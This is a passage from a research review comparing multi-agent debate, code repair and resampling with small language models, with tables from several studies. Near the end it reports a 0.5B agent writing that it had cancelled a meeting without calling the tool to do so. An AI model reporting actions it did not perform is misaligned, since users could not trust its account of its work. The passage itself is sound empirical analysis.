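The rates in the first column overstate how often agents give in. An appendix to the paper defines the measure to include all agents whose answer matches the majority's, even those who held that answer all along. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode had a rate of 97.4% on MMLU-Hard in a round where only 2.2% of its answers changed. A 32B Qwen2.5 model had a rate of 95.4% on GSM-Hard but never abandoned a right answer in the last round.

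The second column also doesn't show how much knowledge the agents lost in the debate, because an outvoted right answer can be a lucky guess. On a question with four options, at least one of ten agents guessing at random will pick the right answer 94% of the time. The share of outvoted right answers on MMLU-Hard was even higher after self-revision, at 21.0% for Qwen and 41.7% for Llama, because the self-revising agents disagreed more.

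The agents' stated confidence couldn't have helped them decide whom to believe. Each message included a confidence score from 0 to 100, but before the debates on GSM-Hard, 78% to 96% of the scores were exactly 100. Qwen's confidence averaged 99.1 when it was right and 97.6 when it was wrong.

### Right agents who yield

Wynn and colleagues found that, across all their debates, agents changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Agents were less likely to abandon a right answer the more other agents shared it. The table shows the effect of two rounds of debate on a three-agent vote, in percentage points, for teams of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

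| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| Three Mistral | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |

The mixed teams lost at least as much as the all-Llama team in five of six cases, so a weaker partner seems to make debate riskier. The only gains were on GSM8K in teams with a majority of Mistral agents. Mistral agents solve only 34.2% of the problems alone, so they have few right answers to lose. The formula predicts this for agents that start far below r / (r + v). Mistral's MMLU scores are doubtful, however. Three Mistral agents scored 24.4% after debate, about what guessing would give, so unreadable answers may have lowered the score.

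Harmful changes can outnumber helpful ones even when right arguments persuade better than wrong ones, if most agents start out right. For example, if 80 of 100 agents start out right, and 10% of them switch to a wrong answer while 20% of the other agents switch to the right one, the team loses eight right answers and gains four.

Switching to the majority answer can also be sensible. Suppose a question has two options and three agents are each right 60% of the time, independently. An agent that disagrees with both of the others has only a 40% chance of being right, so it should switch. If agents always do this, the debate gives the same answer as a majority vote but takes an extra round. The reasoning fails when the other agents share the same error, as copies of one model often do.

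Wynn and colleagues also tried to give the agents a stronger incentive to be right, using a prompt that promised a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one and told them to maximize it. Such an incentive doesn't help an agent that can't tell which solution is right, and harmful changes didn't become clearly rarer. In many cases they became more frequent.

### Debates about etiquette

The best evidence for debate between models of this size comes from questions about social norms. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) used about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "neither" to whether the characters' behavior follows local etiquette. The prompt included the relevant rule of etiquette, which had raised the models' accuracy by 14 to 21 points without debate.

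The researchers tested all 21 pairs of seven 7B to 9B models from different developers. The two models in each pair answered, commented on each other's answers, and gave final answers. If they still disagreed, Google's Gemma 2 27B read the exchange and decided. The table gives averages over all models or pairs.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One answer | 66.9 |
| One model revising its own answer | 68.9 |
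| One debater after the exchange | 71.7 |
| Debate, with the 27B judge | 76.3 |
| The 27B judge alone | 79.2 |

The best pairs of small models reached 79.7% when the 27B model judged their debates. Ki and colleagues conclude that debate lets small models match the 27B model, but on average that model scored higher answering alone than judging the debates.

Some small debaters matched it without the judge's help. The 9B Gemma 2 scored 68.9% alone, 72.5% after revising its own answer and 79.6% after an exchange with the 7.8B EXAONE-3, in a version of the debate that let each model choose between commenting and revising alone. That is the best of more than 80 results for individual debaters, so it probably includes some luck. The average gain of 2.8 points over self-revision is a fairer estimate of what a partner adds.

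The exchange also produced right answers that neither model had given at first. With one answer each, at least one of Llama-3 and Aya-23 was right on 72.9% of the stories. After the exchange, Aya-23 alone was right on 77.5%. A method that only chose between the two models' first answers could not have scored above 72.9%, although some of the gain may come from answering a second time.

The main comparisons don't include a vote that uses as many model calls as a debate. A debate takes six calls, plus a seventh if the judge has to decide, while the baselines take one or three. The results therefore show that debate beats a single model, but not that it beats a vote among several models.

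### Prompts that ask for criticism, and training on debates

A better prompt may reduce harmful changes. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, found that agents often copied a peer's confident wrong answer and preferred longer explanations even when the logic was weak. Their prompt has agents look for a possible error in their own answer, criticize two peers' reasoning, and change their answer only if they can add a new step. The looser version printed for maths problems asks agents to identify errors and then defend their answer, correct it, or explain why they agree with another.

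They count an agent as sycophantic only if it switches to a peer's wrong answer without adding any reasoning, which is a closer measure of yielding than agreement with the majority. On GSM-Plus, the set of altered GSM8K problems, the new prompt lowered the average sycophancy rate from 0.28 to 0.13. Compared with the usual debate prompt, it raised the accuracy of three-agent debates across eight models by 3.7 points on GSM-Plus, 1.9 on GSM8K and 0.7 on a set of science questions.

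They then used the debates to train a single model. The agents debate a problem for up to five rounds, and the team's final answer serves as the label, so the method needs no answer key. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on the same problems, with a reward of 2 points for matching the team's answer, 0.5 for the right format, and up to 0.5 for being brief. After training, the model answers alone in one call. The table shows accuracy on GSM-Plus.

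| Model | One answer (%) | Three-agent debate (%) | Trained model, one answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 53.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.8 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7 | 51.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6 | 60.8 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.8 | 77.3 | 78.9 |

All six models gained at least 6 points and scored higher than the debates they had learned from. In the larger models, the training also improved performance on other subjects. After training on GSM8K, the 8B Llama gained 6.7 points on the harder science questions, while the 1.5B Qwen lost 2.2 on CommonsenseQA. A second round of training added little and often lowered scores, especially for the smallest models. The 1.5B model lost 2.8 of the points it had gained on GSM-Plus.

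The debates may not be responsible for most of these gains. When all agents agreed at once, no debate took place, but the training data still included the problem. Without these problems, the trained 3B Qwen scored 62.7% instead of 69.5%, and the 7B scored 72.5% instead of 74.7%. Answers that agents agree on independently therefore seem to be useful training labels even without debate. Training on labels from a plain vote would show what the debates add.

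Another remedy changes the agents' goal. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, traces the failures to the incentives in common debate formats. Agents who must defend opposing positions produce misleading arguments to win, while those who must reach consensus drop disagreements that contained useful information. The paper proposes ColMAD, a format that instructs agents to work together and share truthful, informative messages.

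ColMAD beat earlier debate formats by up to 10 points on tasks such as finding errors. It also beat single-agent methods with the same budget, which makes it more relevant than most positive results. But the 10-point gain is the best case, and Wynn and colleagues' payoff prompt failed, which shows that instructions about goals don't always work on 7B and 8B models.

### What the successful tasks have in common

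Debate did best on tasks that gave the agents the evidence. The etiquette prompts contain the rule, so a model can check a partner's objection against it. In error detection, the prompt contains the text to be checked. Debate also helped Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue, where the facts are in a passage. In each case, an agent can confirm a good argument by reading. This makes right answers more persuasive than wrong ones, an effect that Choi and colleagues' model leaves out.

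Models of this size are bad at checking school mathematics, though it should also be easy to check. Llama-3.1-8B rejected only 17% of the wrong solutions in the judging test described earlier. If an agent can't find the error in a peer's solution, it can only count how many peers agree, and a vote does that with less computation.

The model's ability seems to matter as well as the task. Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode scored 90% on MMLU-Hard after debate, against 86% for a vote over its first answers and 87% for self-revision. In the first exchange, 3.3% of its answers went from wrong to right and 0.6% from right to wrong. This is consistent with the model being able to judge its peers' arguments. But debate's lead over self-revision was three questions out of 100, and debate didn't help the same model on GSM-Hard.

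Differences between the agents are a weaker explanation. Ki and colleagues paired models from different developers, and a team of five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62% on GSM-Hard with debate and 50% with self-revision. But the same team did worse with debate on MMLU-Hard, scoring 48.0% compared with 54.5% for self-revision, and a team of Qwen and Llama agents did slightly worse with debate on both benchmarks. Each of these teams was tested in only one run of 100 questions.

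The idea that debate works when agents can check the evidence is therefore plausible but largely untested in models of this size. Ki and colleagues' etiquette stories would be a good test of it. Asking each of their seven models for one answer would take seven calls, the same number as a debate with a judge, and a majority vote over those answers wouldn't need the 27B model.

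## Running the code and repairing it with 1B to 3B models

Small models in a debate often can't tell which of two solutions is right. Running the programs against tests settles this without a model's judgment. McAndrews tried this with models of 1B to 3B parameters and concluded that execution feedback is what makes combining small models worthwhile. The models solved more problems with the feedback, but the experiment doesn't show that the error messages were the reason. In most studies that checked, small models did at least as well by starting from scratch as by repairing their code.

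### The loop and its results

In McAndrews's repair loop, a generator writes the first program. If the program fails the benchmark's tests or runs for more than ten seconds, a repairer gets the problem, the failed program and Python's full error message. The repairer has up to three tries. The same model can do both jobs.

The table gives the average share of problems solved over five runs.

| Generator | Repairer | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
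|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 46.7 | 59.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.3 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.1 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | none | 81.5 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 85.1 | 71.9 |

Repair raised Llama's score by 10.6 points on HumanEval and 7.1 on MBPP. Both gains are more than four times the standard deviation between runs, so sampling luck can't explain them. The choice of model mattered more. On HumanEval, the coding model's first attempts scored 24 points higher than Llama did after three repairs.

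The 1.5B Qwen model with Llama as its repairer did as well as Llama in both roles. McAndrews infers that the repairer matters more than the generator. But in one run of each pairing, the two generators solved similar numbers of problems at the first attempt (69 and 76 of 164), so swapping them was unlikely to make much difference. As the repairer, Llama also wrote up to three of the four programs in both pairings. A better test would include the reverse pairing, with Llama generating and Qwen repairing, but the paper has no results for it.

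### Which errors get fixed

The loop fixed some kinds of error far more often than others. The ranges in this table cover the different pairings of models.

| Error | Meaning | Fixed, HumanEval (%) | Fixed, MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NameError | the code uses an undefined name | 50–67 | 25–55 |
| SyntaxError | the code isn't valid Python | 100 (few cases) | 40 (few cases) |
| TypeError | an operation gets the wrong kind of value | 33–67 | 22–67 |
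| AssertionError | the code runs but fails a test | 4–24 | 7–35 |

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, found a similar order in seven models with 8B or more parameters. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of name errors, 66% of syntax errors and 45% of failed assertions.

A NameError message gives the line and the unknown name, which is often enough to fix the error. A failed assertion gives at most an input, the expected result and the actual one. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, attribute the difference to when Python detects the fault. A test fails only if the faulty line runs and produces a wrong value that reaches the output. A crash usually happens as soon as something goes wrong, so its message points close to the fault, whereas an assertion fails only at the end and its message points to the line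 of the test, wherever the fault is.

They also express this in bits. If the fault is equally likely to be in any of 32 lines, finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information, and a bare "failed" supplies at most one. Let L be the faulty line, b the pass-or-fail verdict, y the value the program returned and τ the trace, a record of every variable's value during the run. For a fixed program and test,

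I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ),

where I(L; x) is the average number of bits that x supplies about L. This holds because the trace determines the returned value, which determines the verdict. These are upper limits on what a model could learn from each kind of feedback, and a weak model may learn much less.

Most failures that remain after a repair loop are failed assertions. When Adnan and Kuhn let Qwen2.5-7B attempt five repairs per problem, failed assertions accounted for all 17 of its remaining failures on HumanEval and 77% of those on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks.

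The high fix rates for undefined names don't prove that the error message caused the fixes. A wrong name is often a slip that a model would avoid on a fresh attempt anyway, while a misunderstanding of the problem is more likely to recur. An explicit message also isn't always enough. Seven HumanEval problems went unsolved in every run of all McAndrews's configurations, and in two of them the models kept using the same undefined name even though the message included it.

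### What early stopping prevents

McAndrews also ran the loop without early stopping, so the repairer rewrote programs that had already passed. The table shows one run with Llama in both roles.

| Repair | Problems solved so far, with early stopping | Net change from this repair, without early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76 | – |
| first | 90 | −7 |
| second | 92 | −9 |
| third | 93 | −13 |

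With early stopping, the first repair pass fixed 14 of the 88 failed programs. Without early stopping, the same pass reduced the number of correct programs by 7. If it fixed the same 14 programs, it must have broken about 21 of the 76 correct ones. The net losses from the three passes add up to 29, which would leave 47 problems solved, compared with 93 with early stopping. Over the whole run, the repairer broke 33 of the 76 programs that were correct at the start.

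In other pairings, Llama broke 62% of the correct programs that the 1.5B Qwen had written, while the coding model broke 14% of its own.

The balance formula for debate also applies to repair. In its first pass, Llama fixed 16% of the wrong programs and broke about 28% of the right ones. Repairing every program would therefore help only if fewer than 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.28) = 36% were right beforehand, but 46% were. The same calculation gives a limit of about 60% for the coding model, which started with 80% of its programs right.

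Early stopping is only as reliable as the tests used to identify correct programs. McAndrews's loop stops when a program passes the same tests that determine its score, so it never changes a program that counts as correct. Someone writing new software rarely has such complete tests.

### A search for better pipelines

McAndrews also used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and randomly changes the better designs in a population. Each of its 20 designs specified the models, prompts, temperatures and number of repair stages, and whether an extra model call should analyze the error before the repair. The search scored each generation on 25 HumanEval problems.

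Two of the three completed searches ended with the simple loop. The third added the analysis step, and its design solved an average of 98.2 of 164 problems, against 94.0 for the hand-made loop. That gap is about twice its standard error, so it could still be due to chance. The analysis step also needs up to three more model calls per problem. The search picked this design using problems from the same benchmark.

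The search was set up to favor simple designs. It was more likely to remove a component (18%) than to add an analysis step (5%) or a repair stage (4%), and it penalized each component as much as failing half a problem. The result shows the simple loop is hard to beat under these rules, but it's weaker evidence that a more complex pipeline couldn't help.

Noise also made the search less reliable. When a design that solves 60% of problems is tested on only 25, its score has a standard error of about 10 points, and the highest of many such scores is usually inflated by luck. One winning design solved 22 of its 25 problems, or 88%, but averaged 57% on the full benchmark. Its 25 problems may also have been easier than average. Scores from single runs on the full benchmark were inflated by only 5 to 7%.

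### The missing control

The experiment has no control in which Llama writes up to four independent programs, so the gain from repair could come entirely from the extra attempts rather than the error messages.

McAndrews's results suggest that such a control would do well. Each of the 427 MBPP problems was solved by at least one configuration in at least one run, although the best configuration averaged only 71.9%. Models of this size can evidently solve many problems that a given model fails once.

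McAndrews also reports that pipelines didn't help without execution feedback, but that evidence comes from text tasks. Anthropic's Claude judged 30 comparisons between Qwen2.5-3B alone and a pipeline that passed each prompt to several models in parallel. The pipeline won 1, lost 26 and tied 3. McAndrews calls these experiments exploratory. They differ from the coding experiments in the task, the pipeline and the scoring, so they can't show what the error messages contribute. Removing only the error message from the coding loop would isolate its effect.

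### Repair against resampling at equal cost

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) included the missing control, resampling, in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They tested CodeLlama-13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model wrote some initial programs, then explained and repaired the ones that failed. In the control, it wrote the same total number of programs independently.

On HumanEval, repair raised CodeLlama-13B's pass rate by up to 10% relative to resampling. On APPS, a set of harder problems, only GPT-4 clearly benefited, while CodeLlama and GPT-3.5 mostly did no better than with resampling. The results also depended on the balance between first programs and repairs. Compared with resampling, GPT-4 solved 5% more APPS problems with ten first programs and one repair of each, but 3% fewer with two first programs and ten repairs of each. McAndrews's loop, with one first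 program and up to three repairs, is closer to the second arrangement.

Repair succeeded more often when the errors were explained better. GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with explanations from human programmers. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of 80 explanations from GPT-4 clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 from people. A 3B model's explanations are unlikely to be better than GPT-4's.

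Resampling also did slightly better than repair in later studies with 8B models. In *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) let models write three programs for each competition problem and submit one. Llama-3.1-8B solved 7.7% of the problems with independent programs and 7.0% with repair. The older Llama-3.0-8B solved 2.9% and 2.4%, while the 70B Llama 3.1 solved 24.1% with either method.

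Arimbur compared four repairs with five independent samples on HumanEval.

| Model | First attempt (%) | With repair (%) | Five independent samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.8 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.9 | 93.3 | 90.9 |

The 8B model's 3.1-point gap amounts to five problems, and the settings may have put repair at a disadvantage. Repair used greedy decoding, while resampling used a temperature of 0.8. If a greedy model returns the same failed program, it gets the same error message and prompt again, so it is likely to keep returning that program.

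Arimbur also concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens than resampling. For the 8B model, the totals were 195,000 for repair and 219,000 for resampling. But the resampling total seems to include all five samples for every problem, even when the first one passed. Stopping at the first success would take about 340 samples instead of 820, or roughly 90,000 tokens, less than half of what repair used.

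### Resampling with models of 0.5B to 7B

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) is the most direct test at McAndrews's scale. It used Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5B, 3B and 7B on 378 MBPP problems with additional tests. Each model wrote one program by greedy decoding, then got up to eight retries at a temperature of 0.8, with early stopping.

There were four kinds of retry. Resampling repeated the original prompt. The placebo added the failed program and a notice that it was wrong. Real feedback also gave the failing input, the expected value and the actual value. The fourth kind added an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

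| Size | No retry | Resampling | Placebo | Real feedback | Feedback and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Compared with no retry, feedback raised the 1.5B model's score by 12.2 points, similar to the gains McAndrews reports, but resampling raised it by 18.3. Real feedback was never significantly better than the placebo, so the information in it had no detectable effect. The 1.5B model also wrote fewer tokens with resampling (63,000) than with feedback (129,000) or when it also had to diagnose the failure (345,000).

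Feedback also did worse than resampling with DeepSeek-Coder, by 11.4 points at 1.3B and by a non-significant 2.9 points at 6.7B. An unquantized version of the 1.5B Qwen gave almost the same results as the quantized one, so quantization wasn't the cause.

Verma attributes the placebo's shrinking shortfall against resampling to better first programs, because the shortfall closely tracks each model's first score (a correlation of 0.96 over six configurations). Part of that correlation is arithmetic, since a model that fails fewer problems at first leaves fewer on which the two methods can differ. As a share of the problems each model failed at first, the shortfall was 14% for the 1.5B Qwen, 17% for the 3B and 7% for the 7B. For DeepSeek-Coder, it was 17% at 1.3B and 11% at 6.7B. The 1.3B DeepSeek had the same shortfall as the 3B Qwen, although its first score was only 20.1%. By this measure,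 the shortfall is similar up to 3B and smaller at around 7B.

Given these results, Llama-3.2-3B would probably have gained at least as much from resampling as from repair. This is uncertain because Verma's models specialize in code and Llama doesn't.

Feedback might still be useful on problems where fresh attempts keep failing. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested this with three coding models of 0.5B to 1.5B on 290 cases where all eight earlier samples had failed. Each kind of retry got four new attempts. A case counted as solved only if a program passed both the visible tests and a larger hidden set.

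| Added to the problem | Solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| An instruction to write a corrected, different solution | 23 |
| Up to six failing tests | 15 |
| Failed program and instruction | 8 |
| Failed program, instruction and generic advice | 11 |
| Failed program, instruction and up to six failing tests | 26 |

Showing the model only the failed program and the instruction worked much worse than resampling. The instruction alone made little difference, so most of the harm came from the program or the longer prompt. Adding the failing tests offset the harm, while adding generic advice in the same format didn't, which is evidence that these models can use the content of test results. But even with the failing tests, they only matched resampling, although İşcan had chosen cases where resampling had already failed eight times.

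Resampling and repair with test results solved largely different cases, and each solved 20 that the other did not. Mixing them might therefore help, but two rounds of resampling would also solve partly different cases. Repair seemed to do better on programs that already passed at least a third of the visible tests, solving 10 more of these cases than resampling. İşcan found this pattern only after seeing the results, and in follow-up tests on such near misses, feedback did no better than a placebo.

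The hidden tests also show that early stopping depends on good tests. With resampling, the models passed the visible tests in 42 cases but solved only 26. When given the failed program and its failing tests, they passed the visible tests in 35 cases and again solved 26. A loop that stops once a program passes the visible tests would often return a wrong program on problems this hard.

### The pull of the failed program

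Repair probably does worse than resampling because models often copy the program they are supposed to fix. In Verma's experiment, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) links this to a wider tendency of small agents to repeat an action that has just failed.

Asking for a diagnosis reduced the copying and was the best of Verma's three repair prompts at 3B and 7B, though it was never significantly better than resampling. Arimbur found a similarly small benefit for Llama-3.1-8B. Using a step-by-step prompt for repairs raised the score after two repairs from 75.6% to 77.4%, a gain of three problems, although such a prompt can make a small model's first program worse.

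Prompt length is a weaker explanation. When Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the first-attempt prompts, scores barely changed. But this test didn't involve retries, and İşcan's longer prompts contained more than the failed code, so length may still play some part.

### Cases where feedback beat resampling

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did benefit from feedback when it wrote programs for a simulated robot arm. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, took 252 failed programs for lifting and stacking cubes and allowed five retries, each from the original starting position. Fixed rules classified each failure and added a short instruction prewritten by the researchers, such as a reminder to grasp an object before lifting it. The prompt did not include the failed program.

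| Retry | Failures recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Resampling | 68.3 |
| Instructions for the actual failure | 85.3 |
| Instructions for a different failure | 86.1 |
| The same instructions every time | 86.1 |
| Instructions for the actual failure, plus the failed program to edit | 21.4 |

The instructions helped even when they came from a different failure, so the gain seems to come from general advice about the task. When the prompt included this advice from the start, first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%, although that prompt also had a different general instruction. Across seven settings with 3B and 7B models, feedback beat resampling by 18.1 points. But on a task that required gripping a nut by its rim, the advice to grasp objects at the center lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

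The low score for editing fits the other evidence about failed programs. Aphale and Singh caution that the editing prompt also changed the request from writing a program to revising one, so the program itself may not be the only cause of the low score.

More detailed feedback may also help, especially with failed assertions. Adnan and Kuhn added comments to the failed program showing each variable's values on the lines that had set them. They tested this on tasks that an ordinary loop of six calls had failed to solve, and compared another loop of up to six calls with six independent programs. The results for Qwen2.5-7B follow.

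| Benchmark | Tasks left | Solved by independent programs | Solved with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 320 | 84 | 93 |
| HumanEval | 17 | 9 | 9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 121 | 8 | 3 |

Independent programs solved about a quarter of the BigCodeBench tasks on which the ordinary loop had used up all its calls. Traces solved nine more, a difference small enough to be chance at this size. The 72B model benefited more clearly, solving 58 tasks with traces and 34 with independent programs. Traces also reduced how often the models resubmitted identical code on BigCodeBench, from 28% to 8% across four model sizes. The 7B model solved fewer of these tasks, 76, when it got traces for every failing test instead of just one.

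Small models may also need training to use feedback. *RLEF* (2024) trained an 8B model by reinforcement learning on conversations in which it received execution results and tried again. Before this training, independent samples were mostly the best use of a fixed budget. Afterwards, the model did better when it repaired its programs, and it did best with up to five attempts per conversation.

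## Small agents that repeat the call that just failed

In a repair loop, a model that returns almost the same program wastes one attempt. Repetition can do more harm in an agent, where the model sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The harness usually keeps a transcript of these actions, including failed calls and their error messages, on the assumption that the model will then avoid the same mistakes.

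In *Feedback That Backfires*, Esmail Gumaan tested this assumption on six instruct models with 135M to 1.7B parameters. Recording the failure made all six more likely to write the failed call again. But the models would almost never have written the failed calls in this test themselves, so the result overstates the danger to a running agent.

### Corrective gain, with one tool call as the example

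Gumaan built a simulated office with 12 tools for handling files, contacts, messages and calendar events. To look up a colleague, the model should write `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`. A script makes this call wrong by changing one thing, here the argument's name, as in `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`. In other cases, the script misspells the tool's name, leaves out an argument or writes a date in the wrong format.

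The model doesn't write anything in this test. Gumaan calculates how likely it would be to write the wrong call, before and after the transcript contains that call and its error message. The corrective gain is

G = log P(failed call | before) − log P(failed call | after).

The log-probability of a call is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, measured in nats. Adding one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. If the error message works as intended, the failed call becomes less likely and G is positive.

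The transcript could change the probability in two ways. It contains the text of the call, which the model can copy, and it states that the call failed. To separate these, Gumaan also scored the wrong call after a transcript in which the harness answers it only with "Call recorded." The copying term is the change in log-probability from the original transcript to this neutral one. The meaning term is the further change when the error message replaces the neutral answer. Together they make up the whole change:

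−G = copying + meaning.

Suppose the wrong call for Dana Bergmann has a log-probability of −20 at first, −6 after the neutral answer and −3 after the error message. Copying then adds 14 nats and the meaning of the error message adds 3, so G is −17. These numbers are invented but close to the averages in the experiment. If the model took the error message as a reason to avoid the call, the meaning term would be negative.

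### What the transcript does to the probabilities

Across the six models, the average gain was −17.38 nats per call. Copying contributed 14.50 nats, or 83% of the effect, and meaning 2.84. Per token, the average gain was −1.03 nats, which means that each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely. (Gumaan describes this as a change in the odds, but it is a ratio of probabilities.)

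The repeat probabilities in the table are calculated as if only four calls were possible: the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The last column shows how often greedy decoding would produce an exact copy of the failed call when the transcript already contains it.

| Model | Parameters | Gain per token (nats) | Due to copying (%) | Repeat probability, before → after (%) | Exact greedy repeats (%) |
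|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135M | −1.21 | 91 | 14 → 88 | 43 |
| SmolLM2 | 360M | −0.93 | 86 | 12 → 75 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | −0.94 | 71 | 1 → 60 | 3 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | −1.47 | 85 | 1 → 30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | −0.92 | 76 | 1 → 25 | 0 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7B | −0.71 | 84 | 5 → 48 | 27 |

On average, the repeat probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54, and exact greedy repeats rose from 0% to 19%. But nearly all the greedy repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B had the most negative gain per token, yet it would never have repeated the call. We therefore can't tell from a negative corrective gain what a model will write next.

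The correct call also became more likely, by 4.3 nats on average, because it shares most of its text with the failed one. The failed call gained about 13 nats more than the correct one.

Whether a call had worked had little effect on whether the models repeated it. When Gumaan replaced the error message with one reporting success, the log-probability of repeating the call fell by only 0.8 nats on average. This effect was in the wrong direction, since it made the models slightly more likely to repeat a failed call than a successful one. A likely reason is that an error message often names the tool and the argument again.

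In further tests with SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, neither a shorter error message nor a longer one with a hint made a detectable difference either. When the transcript showed the same call failing twice instead of once, the log-probability of that call rose by another 3.3 nats. Most of the effect disappeared when the transcript showed a different wrong call, so the effect depends on the specific text and not just on the presence of a failure.

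Gumaan found a similar result in program repair with the three smallest models. The script made one small change to a correct MBPP program, such as reversing a comparison, and Python supplied the error message. The gain was again about −1 nat per token. This time the error message discouraged repetition slightly, by 0.7 nats for SmolLM2-360M, but copying encouraged it by 71 nats.

### Mistakes the models would hardly have made

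A rise of 17.38 nats makes a call about 35 million times as likely. Since no probability can exceed 1, a typical failed call must have started with a probability of at most one in 35 million. Gumaan scripted the mistakes so that every model would face the same ones, which is sensible for comparing models. But a real agent's failed calls are ones it was already likely to write. A call that starts with a probability of 30% can rise by at most 1.2 nats, but it can fall much further.

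When a model chose a call itself, keeping the record of that call in the prompt can instead make the model less likely to repeat it. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 300 points from the runs of a Qwen3-8B agent and sampled its next action eight times at each. The agent repeated its latest completed call in 3.3% of samples when the prompt included that call and its result, and in 48.8% when they were deleted. Many of these calls had worked, and repeating one makes sense if its result is gone, so this isn't a direct test of error messages.

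### Four remedies, tested with a model that acts for itself

If copying is the problem, the harness could hide the failed call from the model or block the model from writing it again. Gumaan compared four changes to the standard transcript.

- **Description.** The harness replaces the failed call with a short note about what went wrong, for example that an attempt to use `find_contact` failed because of an unknown argument name. It generates the note from the type of error, without another model call.
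- **Blocking.** The transcript stays the same, but the model can't write the failed call again. If it has written all but the last token of that call, the harness sets the probability of that last token to zero. Blocking the first token would also rule out the corrected call, which starts the same way.
- **Deletion.** The harness removes the failed call and the error message, and the model tries again.
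- **Instruction.** The system prompt tells the model not to repeat a failed call and to change it before trying again.

In the probability test, the description removed 76% of the average effect. A note that the attempt had failed, with no diagnosis, worked at least as well in the two models Gumaan tested with it, so the diagnosis doesn't account for the reduction in copying. The instruction had no detectable effect.

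Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six actions per task. The table shows how often a failed action exactly repeated an earlier failed one, and how many runs used all six actions after such a repeat.

| Treatment of a failure | Repeats among failed actions (%) | Runs ending in a loop (%) | Tasks solved, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transcript | 31 | 29 | 10 |
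| Instruction | 24 | 17 | 14 |
| Description | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Blocking | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Description and blocking | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Deletion | 80 | 67 | 8 |

Deletion did worst because greedy decoding gives the same output for the same prompt. After a call failed, the model repeated it until it ran out of actions, and all 16 unsolved tasks ended in this loop.

This comparison also weakens the paper's main claim. For the model's own mistakes, the standard transcript, which includes the failed call and its error message, led to far fewer repeats than a transcript without them (31% against 80%). A description of the failure might work better still (16%), but with so few tasks the difference between 31% and 16% could be chance.

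Blocking reduced repetition by 23 points (95% interval 10 to 38), but the agent solved exactly the same tasks as before. The instruction raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, with no clear effect on repetition. Even if the agent still solved every task it had solved before, an exact paired test on the four extra successes gives p = 0.125, though Gumaan considers the gain real. In one passage, Gumaan writes that the description raised success and the instruction increased repetition, but the table shows the reverse of both.

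Less repetition didn't help because the model had other problems. In 18% of its actions, it wrote prose instead of a call. For example, it wrote that it had cancelled a meeting without calling the tool that cancels it. Another 5% were calls that hit a 32-token limit.

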